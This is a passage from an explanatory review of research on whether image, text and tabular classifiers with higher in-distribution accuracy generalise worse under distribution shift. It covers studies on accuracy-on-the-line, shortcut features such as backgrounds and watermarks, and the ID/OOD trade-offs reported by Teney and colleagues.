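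The other condition rules out such lopsided changes. It limits how much the shift can alter the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers among any three models, excluding examples that all three get right or all three get wrong. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, these frequencies fell by at most 31% and rose by at most 38%, give or take less than one percentage point.

A shift of that size doesn't by itself guarantee that models' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line. Mania and Sra construct three models with ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% that make their mistakes independently, and a shift within the limits measured for ImageNetV2. The models' OOD accuracies are 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6%, so the middle model has the lowest OOD accuracy. If the models had been perfectly ordered, the middle one could have been at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two.

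The two conditions also help identify the problem with Waterbirds. In the invented example from the beginning, classifier A has 95% ID accuracy and classifier B has 90%. B may be right where A is wrong on as few as 20 of the 1,000 photographs, or 2%, which is well within the range that Mania and Sra measured on ImageNet. On ID data, A would then be right on almost every photograph that B gets right. But those 20 photographs all show birds on unusual backgrounds, and a test that puts half of each bird type on each background raises the share of photographs that only B gets right from 2% to 20%. This tenfold increase is far outside the limits for ImageNetV2. An inverse trend needs a shift that gives much more weight to the examples that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong.

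Mania and Sra leave open whether trained models resemble each other so much because of the data, the types of model or something else. They also prove only that their conditions are sufficient for linear trends, so the trends may arise in other ways.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a related pattern that can be measured without labels. The agreement of two networks is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer, right or wrong. When OOD accuracy was linear in ID accuracy, OOD agreement was also linear in ID agreement, and for neural networks the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer with unlabelled images from a new hospital can therefore measure how often pairs of networks agree on them, fit the agreement line, and use it to estimate each network's accuracy at that hospital. If the agreements don't form a line, the estimate may be unreliable. The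 paper reports the pattern across many networks and benchmarks but does not claim that it is universal.

### Four patterns in 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel and colleagues ran a broader test than Miller and colleagues, with about ten times as many networks. They grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks, with the same labels for every dataset in a task. For example, one task has photographs, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object, and another has pictures from wildlife cameras. They trained networks on one dataset and tested them on another from the same task, which gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data.

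Wenzel and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned more than 31,000 of them, meaning they continued the training on a new task. The networks came from nine architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The fine-tuning used all the available data, 100 examples per class or 10 examples per class. They also compared training the whole network with training only its final layer, and tried three levels of data augmentation.

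Wenzel and colleagues plotted OOD against ID accuracy for each pair and saw four typical patterns. In some pairs the dots formed a rising line, as in the earlier studies. In others they formed a vertical line, because networks with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, differed widely in OOD accuracy. Some pairs gave a horizontal line near the bottom of the plot, because every network failed on the OOD data whatever its ID accuracy. The remaining pairs gave a cloud with no clear trend. No pair gave a falling line, which would have meant that OOD accuracy dropped as ID accuracy rose.

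The rising line was therefore not typical, although the ImageNet results had suggested it was. When Wenzel and colleagues tested the same networks on the usual ImageNet shifts, they lay almost perfectly on a line, but they did not on the new tasks.

Wenzel and colleagues doubt that a vertical line only means the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If some networks were simply better, the same ones should come out on top in every OOD test, but the order seemed largely random from one ID/OOD pair to the next. A statistical analysis of all their measurements also suggests that ID accuracy doesn't fully determine OOD accuracy. One underlying factor accounted for most of the variation in ID accuracy and contributed strongly to OOD accuracy, but a separate factor appeared only in the OOD measurements.

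Even so, ID error predicted OOD error better than any other measure tested that needs only one dataset. The other measures included accuracy on artificially corrupted images and calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Wenzel and colleagues first predicted OOD accuracy from ID accuracy in each pair, then found that the other measures explained little of the remaining error. Accuracy on a further OOD dataset from the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, so a developer who can get labelled data from even one other source should use it.

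The nine architectures ranked in nearly the same order by average ID error as by average OOD error. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest error on both, at 10.1% ID and 36.4% OOD. DenseNet169, a convolutional network, had the highest, at 14.5% and 44.3%. But ViT-B and ResNet50 tied at 12.4% ID error and differed by about two points OOD. Wenzel and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between architectures, because the networks were pretrained with different procedures and, in some cases, on different data.

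Wenzel and colleagues' advice to maximise ID accuracy rests mainly on the absence of falling lines. It helps in the pairs with a rising line. In the pairs with a vertical line, the networks are already close to 100%, so they have hardly any ID accuracy left to gain, and the advice doesn't help to choose among networks that may differ greatly on new data. It does no harm there either, unless the study missed networks that would have shown a conflict, as Teney and colleagues suspect. Wenzel and colleagues accept that trade-offs may exist and suggest only that they are uncommon in test sets not designed to be adversarial.

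### Tabular data

Banks, hospitals and governments often make predictions from tables, with one row per person and one column per attribute. Distribution shifts in tables may behave differently from those in images. A photograph usually contains the information needed to label it, while a table can leave out relevant factors, such as the state of the local economy when the task is to predict income.

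*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting diabetes across racial groups, hospital readmission across sources of admission and loan repayment across levels of estimated risk. The benchmark includes only tasks where well-tuned standard models lost accuracy on the new data, by about 1 to 34 percentage points. Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81.

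That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools tasks of different difficulty. In an invented example, two models score 90% and 92% ID and 85% and 83% OOD on an easy task. On a hard task, two models score 70% and 72% ID and 62% and 60% OOD. The model with higher ID accuracy does worse OOD on both tasks, yet the correlation across all four results is 0.98. A pooled correlation mostly shows that tasks that are easy ID also tend to be easy OOD.

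Much of the remaining variation came from changes in the proportions of the labels. For example, a model trained where 10% of people have a condition will be miscalibrated where 40% do. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy fell more in tasks where these proportions changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). Together, ID accuracy and the change in proportions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. A model can thus lose many points of accuracy on new data for a reason unrelated to any particular spurious feature.

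The methods designed for robustness did not provide a way to trade ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy. Some narrowed the gap between the two, but on average they did so by lowering ID accuracy, without raising OOD accuracy. No method consistently beat standard tree-based models such as XGBoost. Similarly, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that recent causal methods for generalising to new domains did no better than standard predictors trained on the causal features.

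Gardner and colleagues selected each method's settings by ID accuracy, so their comparison leaves out settings that give up ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) plotted all 200 settings they tried for each of 22 methods on WhyShift, a benchmark they built from census and traffic data. They also separated two causes of lost accuracy. One is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and label stays the same, as when a population gets older. The other is a change in the relation itself. For example, people with the same recorded education and occupation have different chances of a high income in California and in Puerto Rico.

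| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
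| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |

The two highest R² values belong to the two settings where most of the loss came from a changed mix of inputs. Liu and colleagues created the shift from younger to older people by resampling Californians, because nearly all the natural shifts they found involved mainly a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. That change accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or times with a loss of more than eight points.

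Below the top two rows, the order is irregular. The taxi data has the largest share due to a changed relation but only the third-highest R², so the type of shift does not precisely predict the strength of the correlation. An R² near zero means that the line explains little of the variation, and is not evidence that more accurate models do worse.

Liu and colleagues argue, however, that a changed relation between inputs and labels may force a real trade-off. When the more probable label for the same input differs between two places, the conflict described above, a model that predicts well in one may have to predict badly in the other. They measure this conflict by relative regret, which compares the errors of the best model for the old data and the best model for the new data when both are tested on the new data. A relative regret of 100% means that the first model makes twice as many mistakes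 as the second. Relative regret was small when they trained on the largest demographic group in each of five popular datasets and tested on the smallest, so popular benchmarks may contain fewer conflicts than the shifts between places that WhyShift covers.

### Studies from 2025

More recent work has mostly corrected for the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under nuisance shifts of gradually increasing strength, again found that the two were correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy under the shifts. Within one family of vision transformers, however, the larger models did better on the shifted images because they were more accurate in general. The correlation between size and OOD accuracy in that family was −0.36 once ID accuracy was held constant.

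*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether, in language tasks, models that do well on one OOD test also do well on others. It controls for ID performance because models that do better in distribution are likely to do better on every OOD test, which would make any two tests look related.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found that some correlations between measures depended on the group of models. Among convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, those with more adversarial robustness tended to have less OOD robustness. Convolutional networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet did not show this negative correlation. Although this result concerns adversarial robustness rather than ID accuracy, it shows that a correlation found in one group of models may not hold in another.

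### From a trend to the frontier

These studies directly test whether more accurate models generalise worse, and the results are mostly evidence against it. Higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy on many image datasets and some tabular ones, and the relation was weak or absent elsewhere. If more accurate models tended to generalise worse, the trend would have appeared in at least some of the 172 dataset pairs that Wenzel and colleagues studied. An inverse trend could still occur under shifts that these studies did not include, or on subsets of the test data that overall accuracy hides.

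A close fit to the line also limits how large a trade-off at the frontier can be, at least among the models on the plot. Mania and Sra report that 66 ImageNet models all lie within about one point of the fitted curve for ImageNetV2. The model with the highest ID accuracy is therefore at most about one point below the curve, and every other model is at most about one point above it. Since the curve rises, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy loses at most about two points of OOD accuracy compared with the best model in the collection. Camelyon17 has no such guarantee, because models with the same ID accuracy differ by 45 points in OOD accuracy.

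The largest deviation from the line matters here, and R² is a poor substitute for it. When a collection runs from very weak models to very strong ones, the gap between them accounts for most of the variation in accuracy, so a few strong models can fall well below the line without lowering R² much. Even if the largest deviation is small, it describes only the models in the collection. Miller and colleagues make the same reservation when they write that improving ID performance may not be the only or best way to improve OOD performance.

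The correlations provide the least evidence about how much accuracy models lose when a spurious feature is removed, because the fitted lines do not compare models trained with and without it. Models can even rely more on a spurious feature as they improve along a rising trend, as in the two-feature model when that feature was half as strong on the new data.

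## Do more accurate image classifiers rely more on backgrounds and other shortcuts?

Several groups have directly measured how much classifiers rely on spurious features, often called shortcuts, because a rising trend between ID and OOD accuracy does not show which features the classifiers use. They change or isolate one known shortcut and test classifiers of differing accuracy on the resulting images. In most of these tests, the more accurate classifiers relied on the shortcut less, but the trend is loose and has clear exceptions.

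### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out the object in each photograph and pasted it onto another background. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class, so it carries no information about the label. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Both versions have rough edges from the cutting and pasting, so the edges should not affect the gap much.

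Another version covers the object with a strip of background, so the classifier can use only the background. Random guessing would score 11%. The table shows five classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| ImageNet accuracy | Background only | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 77.6% (ResNet-50) | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
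| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

The three most accurate classifiers have smaller gaps than the other two, although ResNet-50 has the smallest gap of all. More accurate classifiers also tend to have higher accuracy on the background alone. Xiao and colleagues saw both patterns again in five networks they trained only on the nine classes. Background-only accuracy rose from 41.5% in the least accurate of these networks to 45.7% in the most accurate, while the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points.

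The two patterns are compatible. Background-only accuracy measures how much a classifier has learned about backgrounds, while the gap measures how much the background affects its predictions when the object is also present. A classifier that has learned more about both backgrounds and objects can be more accurate on background-only images and still classify by the object when the two conflict.

How a classifier gains accuracy also seems to affect how much it relies on backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on up to sixteen times as many images, accuracy rose on every version of the test, but the background gap barely changed. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones shrank the gap by 2.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

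### Accuracy on altered images and accuracy lost

ResNet-50 looks more robust than the most accurate classifier in the table when measured by background gap (6.0 points against 7.8), but less robust when measured by accuracy on random backgrounds (76.3% against 77.6%).

A more accurate classifier can rely more on backgrounds and still get more photographs right from the object alone. In an invented example, two classifiers, C and D, label the same 1,000 photographs. C gets 700 right from the object alone and another 100 only when the background fits, for a total of 800. D gets 760 right from the object alone and another 140 only when the background fits, for a total of 900.

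| | Usual backgrounds | Uninformative backgrounds | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| D | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

D depends on backgrounds for more of its correct answers than C does, but is more accurate on both tests. As in the two-feature model, a classifier can rely more on a spurious feature and still generalise better.

A developer who expects unfamiliar backgrounds should compare classifiers by their accuracy on images with altered backgrounds. The drop in accuracy from the original images to the altered ones is a poor guide to that choice, as is the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but the drop helps show which features a model uses. A model with a large drop may also do badly under harsher shifts, such as when backgrounds are consistently associated with the wrong class.

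### Photographs of the shortcut without the object

A classifier may fail on pasted images just because they look unnatural. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used real photographs instead. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows something that often appears with the class but not the class itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird or graffiti without a freight car. A classifier that mistakes these objects for the class can still have high accuracy on the standard test set, which may contain few or no such photographs.

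Neuhaus and colleagues score a classifier on each class separately. The hummingbird score, for example, is the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a randomly chosen photograph from Spurious ImageNet. A score of 1 means the classifier always ranks the real object higher, and 0.5 is chance level. They average the score over the 100 classes.

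Neuhaus and colleagues report that more accurate models generally score better. The relation is weaker among models trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset. Their figures for 23 such models, excluding two adversarially trained networks, give a correlation of about 0.47 between accuracy and score. VOLO-D5, the most accurate of the 23 at 87.1%, also has the best score, 0.882. But ResNet101 is more accurate than ResNet50 (82.8% against 81.2%) and scores much worse (0.748 against 0.851).

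Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers mistook it for the class. Those four, which include a ConvNeXt-B and an EfficientNet-B5, may therefore look worse in the comparison than equally accurate models that weren't used to select the photographs.

They also compared models trained only on standard ImageNet with models that first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes.

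| Architecture | ImageNet only: accuracy | Score | ImageNet-21k first: accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 85.7% | 0.851 | 86.8% | 0.893 |
| DeiT3-S | 81.4% | 0.851 | 83.1% | 0.845 |

Accuracy rose in all ten architectures with results for both kinds of training, and the score rose in all but DeiT3-S. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags. A model that has learned the class "bird feeder" is less likely to treat a feeder as part of a hummingbird. If so, the richer labels reduce the reliance on spurious features, and the same training also raises accuracy. Part of the benefit disappears when the model is then trained on standard ImageNet, with the score of ViT-B falling from 0.931 to 0.917.

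Even a high score leaves room for many errors, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a classifier gave every real quill a probability of 99% and every page of handwriting 90%, its score would be perfect although it mislabelled all the handwriting. The ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-21k, for example, scores 0.93 for "quill" but labels more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. For the class "puck", Neuhaus and colleagues report that all the photographs of ice hockey without a visible puck got the label "puck". They conclude that the model never learned the object, because the puck is too small in the training photographs or missing from them.

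### A watermark on every image

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) identifies a less obvious shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cardboard boxes, the class "carton", have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have one, and ResNet-50 labels only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

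To test how much models rely on the watermark, Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models they tested. The table shows six of these models. Its last column gives the increase in accuracy on carton photographs when the watermark is added.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-W | Accuracy lost (points) | Gain on cartons (points) |
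|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | 26.7 | 40 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 67.2% | 8.7 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 73.4% | 6.2 | 34 |
| RG-32gf | 80.8% | 66.7% | 14.1 | 32 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE pretraining | 86.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 | 30 |
| ViT-H/14, SWAG pretraining | 88.5% | 85.4% | 3.1 | 18 |

The two most accurate models lost the least accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if more accurate models relied more on shortcuts. But accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. ResNet-50 lost three times as much as ViT-B/32, although the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

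The gain on cartons is more direct evidence of the shortcut than the overall loss, since a watermark should not make a box easier to recognise. The gain also varies much less between models. ResNet-50 lost more than seven times as much accuracy overall as the ViT-H/14 with MAE pretraining, but its gain on cartons was only a third larger. Small differences in this column mean little, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class and one photograph changes accuracy by two percentage points.

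A watermark can also lower accuracy by hiding part of the object. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" across all images rose by 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 26.7. Across all the models, the probability rose by 1.7 points and accuracy fell by 10.7. Average probabilities and error rates are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the drop in accuracy was not caused by models mistaking other things for cartons. The best models may therefore do better partly because they cope better with clutter in general.

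### Several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues also measured the background gap of models trained on more data or with other methods, and compared each with a standard ImageNet classifier of the same architecture. Nine of the models that did not use Li and colleagues' own method were more accurate than their standard counterparts. Five of these had a larger background gap and four had a smaller one, so the trend that Xiao and colleagues found does not hold reliably here.

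Models with the same pretraining had very different background gaps depending on how they were then trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-B/16 pretrained on 3.6 billion images. The version with only its final layer trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 81.9% and a gap of 10.4 points, while the version with the whole network fine-tuned had an accuracy of 85.3% and a gap of 4.4 points. A standard ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 81.1% and a gap of 5.4 points.

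Whether more accurate models appear to rely more on texture can depend on whether we compare their accuracy on altered images or the accuracy they lose. Li and colleagues tested models on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture. A standard ViT-L fell from 79.7% on ImageNet to 18.2% on the stylised images, a loss of 61.4 points. A fine-tuned ViT-L with larger-scale pretraining fell from 88.1% to 24.6%, a loss of 63.5 points. Li and colleagues interpret the larger drop as greater reliance on texture, but the second model is also about six points more accurate on the stylised images.

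"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" mainly shows that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. The paper demonstrates this on UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car and another object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background is urban or rural, and the object is typical of one of those settings, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

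Li and colleagues then applied group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, using labels for one shortcut or both. The last three columns show how many percentage points accuracy falls below ID accuracy when the named feature does not match the car.

| Training | ID accuracy | Background | Extra object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
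| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels alone, reliance on the background fell but reliance on the extra object more than doubled. This may be because 95% of cars on an unusual background still have the usual extra object, so a model can reduce its errors in that group by using the object more.

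Methods that try to infer the shortcut labels had a similar problem. Several of them train an ordinary model briefly and treat the images it gets wrong as likely to lack the shortcut. On UrbanCars, the ordinary model mainly followed the background after one pass through the data and used the extra object more after the second. JTT, one such method, reduced the accuracy lost to a mismatched background to 8.1 points when based on the one-pass model, but raised the accuracy lost to a mismatched object to 13.3. When based on the two-pass model, it raised the background loss to 23.3 points and reduced the object loss to 5.3.

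The evidence on ImageNet is weaker. Training on altered backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points and raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but that increase represents only three photographs. The side effect can also be avoided. A method that Li and colleagues designed for several known shortcuts reduced all three losses on UrbanCars to below six points.

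This result means that a test of one spurious feature can't show how much a model relies on spurious features overall. Even if more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, they may still rely heavily on watermarks or textures.

### When spurious features help and when they hurt

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) estimated how common spurious features are across ImageNet. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five internal features that best predicted the class in one adversarially trained network. Five people then judged from highlighted images whether each feature belonged to the object or was spurious. They judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, including at least one feature in 357 classes and all five in 15 classes.

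These numbers depend on the method. Neuhaus and colleagues used a different network and a stricter criterion, under which the feature alone had to trigger the class. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. They also found some that the other method had missed, such as the bird feeder.

Singla and colleagues call a feature spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Mountains are spurious for the classes "ski" and "marmot" but core features for "valley" and "volcano". A spurious feature can still be useful and stable. For example, the flame is spurious for "matchstick", but when its glare hides the match, the flame is good evidence that a match is there.

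Some features cause errors even on ordinary ImageNet images. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. Neuhaus and colleagues found that many photographs of fountains with a water jet were misclassified as fireboats. A classifier that relied less on water jets might therefore be more accurate on ImageNet, at least for fountains.

Backgrounds help classifiers more often than they hurt them. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to label about 35% of the test images correctly, while the background caused errors in only a few. This supports the premise that using such features can raise ID accuracy. But relying on backgrounds is risky when they change. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network predict the background's class.

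Singla and colleagues also measured core accuracy, a model's accuracy after noise is added to everything outside the object's core features. Among 42 trained models, some with the same accuracy on clean images had very different core accuracies, which is another case of underspecification. Singla and colleagues found transformers more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, but Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear difference. On ImageNet-W, the standard transformers lost less accuracy than the standard convolutional networks. A ranking of architectures on one shortcut evidently does not carry over to others.

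### Texture and overall shape

The introduction to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) states a version of the hypothesis about local detail, saying that modern networks use local shortcuts which give them high accuracy on ImageNet but make them brittle.

A study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, published in *iScience* in September 2026, tested how well networks recognise objects by overall shape (described in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026). The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks. Some images were black silhouettes, some were patches of texture without an outline, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its outline. None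 of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Voss (2026) adds in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the weakness appeared in every architecture tested.

Highly accurate networks also classified objects by shape less often than people did in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, which used images combining the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five top-performing networks correctly classified the shape in 35% of trials on average, and people did so in 87%. The tasks were not identical, because the researchers told people which cue to use but inferred the networks' preference from the probabilities of the two answers.

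High accuracy therefore does not require using shape as humans do. But the hypothesis is about how networks differ from each other, and a weakness they all share could grow, shrink or stay the same as accuracy rises. Testing the hypothesis would mean plotting each network's accuracy on silhouettes, and its drop in accuracy from ordinary images to silhouettes, against its accuracy on ordinary images.

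## When do more accurate models generalise worse?

Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in any of their 172 dataset pairs. This didn't match the experience of Teney and colleagues, who suspected that the choice of models had hidden such correlations. They looked for them on datasets already popular in OOD research and found several. Other groups have reported related patterns in language tasks, in small subgroups of the data and in a specially selected set of photographs.

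### Tumour detection across hospitals

The main experiment uses Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images on which models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy differed by up to 45 points at a new hospital. Teney and colleagues started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which its final linear layer converts into a score for each class.

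Teney and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the final layer. For each of ten networks, they used ten new seeds and each training length from one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 models from ordinary training (ERM). They then repeated the procedure with a method that trains 24 final layers at once and pushes them to differ from one another, which gave another 24,000 models.

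The method comes from Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. As applied to Camelyon17, it minimises this loss:

- total loss = classification loss + λ × diversity loss
- diversity loss = Σₓ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h), where h = f(x)

The classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the diversity loss, x is a training image, h is the list of features that the fixed network f computes from it, and gᵢ(h) is the highest class score that classifier i gives the image. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) measures how much a slight increase in each feature would change this score, so it indicates which features the classifier uses. The sums run over all training images and all 276 pairs of classifiers.

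The dot product multiplies two gradients feature by feature and adds up the products. Suppose there are only two features, cell shape and stain colour. If two classifiers both have the gradient (2, 2), their dot product is 8. If one uses only shape, with gradient (2.8, 0), and the other only colour, with gradient (0, 2.8), their dot product is 0. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the classifiers towards different features. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours difference over accuracy. Teney and colleagues chose λ = 10 and 24 classifiers because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

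*Evading the Simplicity Bias* compares the classifiers' gradients rather than their weights because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Gradients relate directly to predictions on new data, because near a training image, a classifier's score is roughly its score on that image plus the gradient multiplied by the change in features. The classification loss makes all the classifiers agree on the training images, but if their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as inputs move away from those images.

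With nearly all ten networks, the ERM models' OOD accuracy fell as their ID accuracy rose with further training. The seed of the final layer made little difference. The diversified models covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, from about 70% upwards. On several of the networks, their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Some diversified models had lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy than the ERM models built on the same network. Teney and colleagues suggest that models overfit to the ID data beyond the peak in OOD accuracy.

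The effect among ordinary models is small. ERM models built on the same network differ by at most about two percentage points in both in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the dataset's OOD validation set. OOD accuracy is around 80% for the worst network and 88% for the best. A developer with some OOD data would therefore gain more by choosing the right network than by stopping the training of its final layer early.

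### How the same models form a vertical line

Teney and colleagues then replotted their ERM models, keeping only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the dots formed a vertical line like those Wenzel and colleagues had seen.

Invented figures for three networks show how this happens.

| Network | ID after 1 epoch | OOD after 1 epoch | ID after 10 epochs | OOD after 10 epochs |
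|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97.0% | 81.5% | 97.4% | 80.5% |
| Q | 96.9% | 71.5% | 97.3% | 70.5% |
| R | 97.1% | 61.5% | 97.5% | 60.5% |

Further training raises each network's ID accuracy by 0.4 points and lowers its OOD accuracy by one point. A researcher who records results only once, after ten epochs, has one dot per network and can't see this change. The three dots differ by 0.2 points in ID accuracy and by 20 points in OOD accuracy, so they form a nearly vertical line.

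Teney and colleagues conclude that earlier studies sampled too narrow a range of models. Varying the architecture may not widen that range much, because different architectures often learn similar features. In an experiment in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, each image was a collage of four blocks, any one of which was enough to predict the label. The easiest block to learn showed a handwritten digit. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues trained 32 ordinary models in each of five runs and tried several popular regularisers. Every model used only the digit, and none did better than chance when another block was the only informative one.

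Selecting models by ID accuracy narrows the sample further, because it discards the models near the OOD peak if that peak comes earlier in training. Teney and colleagues criticise Spawrious, a paper introducing an image benchmark, on these grounds. Spawrious tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained 98–99% with all of them, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. A correlation would have been very hard to detect with so little variation in ID accuracy.

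This explains how a study could miss an inverse correlation, but it doesn't show that the vertical lines in Wenzel and colleagues' plots contain large inverse correlations. On Camelyon17, the trend hidden among the ERM models was much smaller than the differences between networks, so the vertical line accurately described most of the variation.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets, which they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. They used standard training methods without a diversity loss, ran each method with ten seeds, and recorded ID and OOD performance after every epoch. They report inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, to differing extents.

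| Dataset | Task | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort preprints into 172 subject categories | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Clear when the whole model is fine-tuned, minimal when only a linear classifier is trained |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
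| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict readmission to hospital | Mostly rising |

In the three WildTime datasets, the ID and OOD data come from different periods. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a small language model, on WildTime-arXiv. Across all methods, seeds and epochs, ID accuracy ranged from about 44 to 54% and OOD accuracy from about 39 to 49%. Within a run, ID and OOD accuracy generally peaked at different epochs. Methods with higher OOD accuracy also tended to have lower ID accuracy. A developer who used ID accuracy to choose a method or decide when to stop training would therefore have lost OOD accuracy.

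On Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues measured OOD performance by worst-group accuracy. They tested fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and linear classifiers trained on fixed ResNet-50 features, and found inverse patterns with both. Accuracy varied much more than on Camelyon17. Among the linear classifiers, ID accuracy ranged from about 87% to 97% and worst-group accuracy from about 52% to 88%.

*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023), a companion study, helps explain these two results by examining one of the methods from the comparison. Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples, and selective mixup chooses the pairs by a rule, such as requiring the two examples to belong to different classes. The rule also changes how often each class appears in training. With two classes, for instance, pairing every example with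 one from the other class makes the classes equally common. To separate this effect from that of blending, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad trained models on the selected pairs without blending them.

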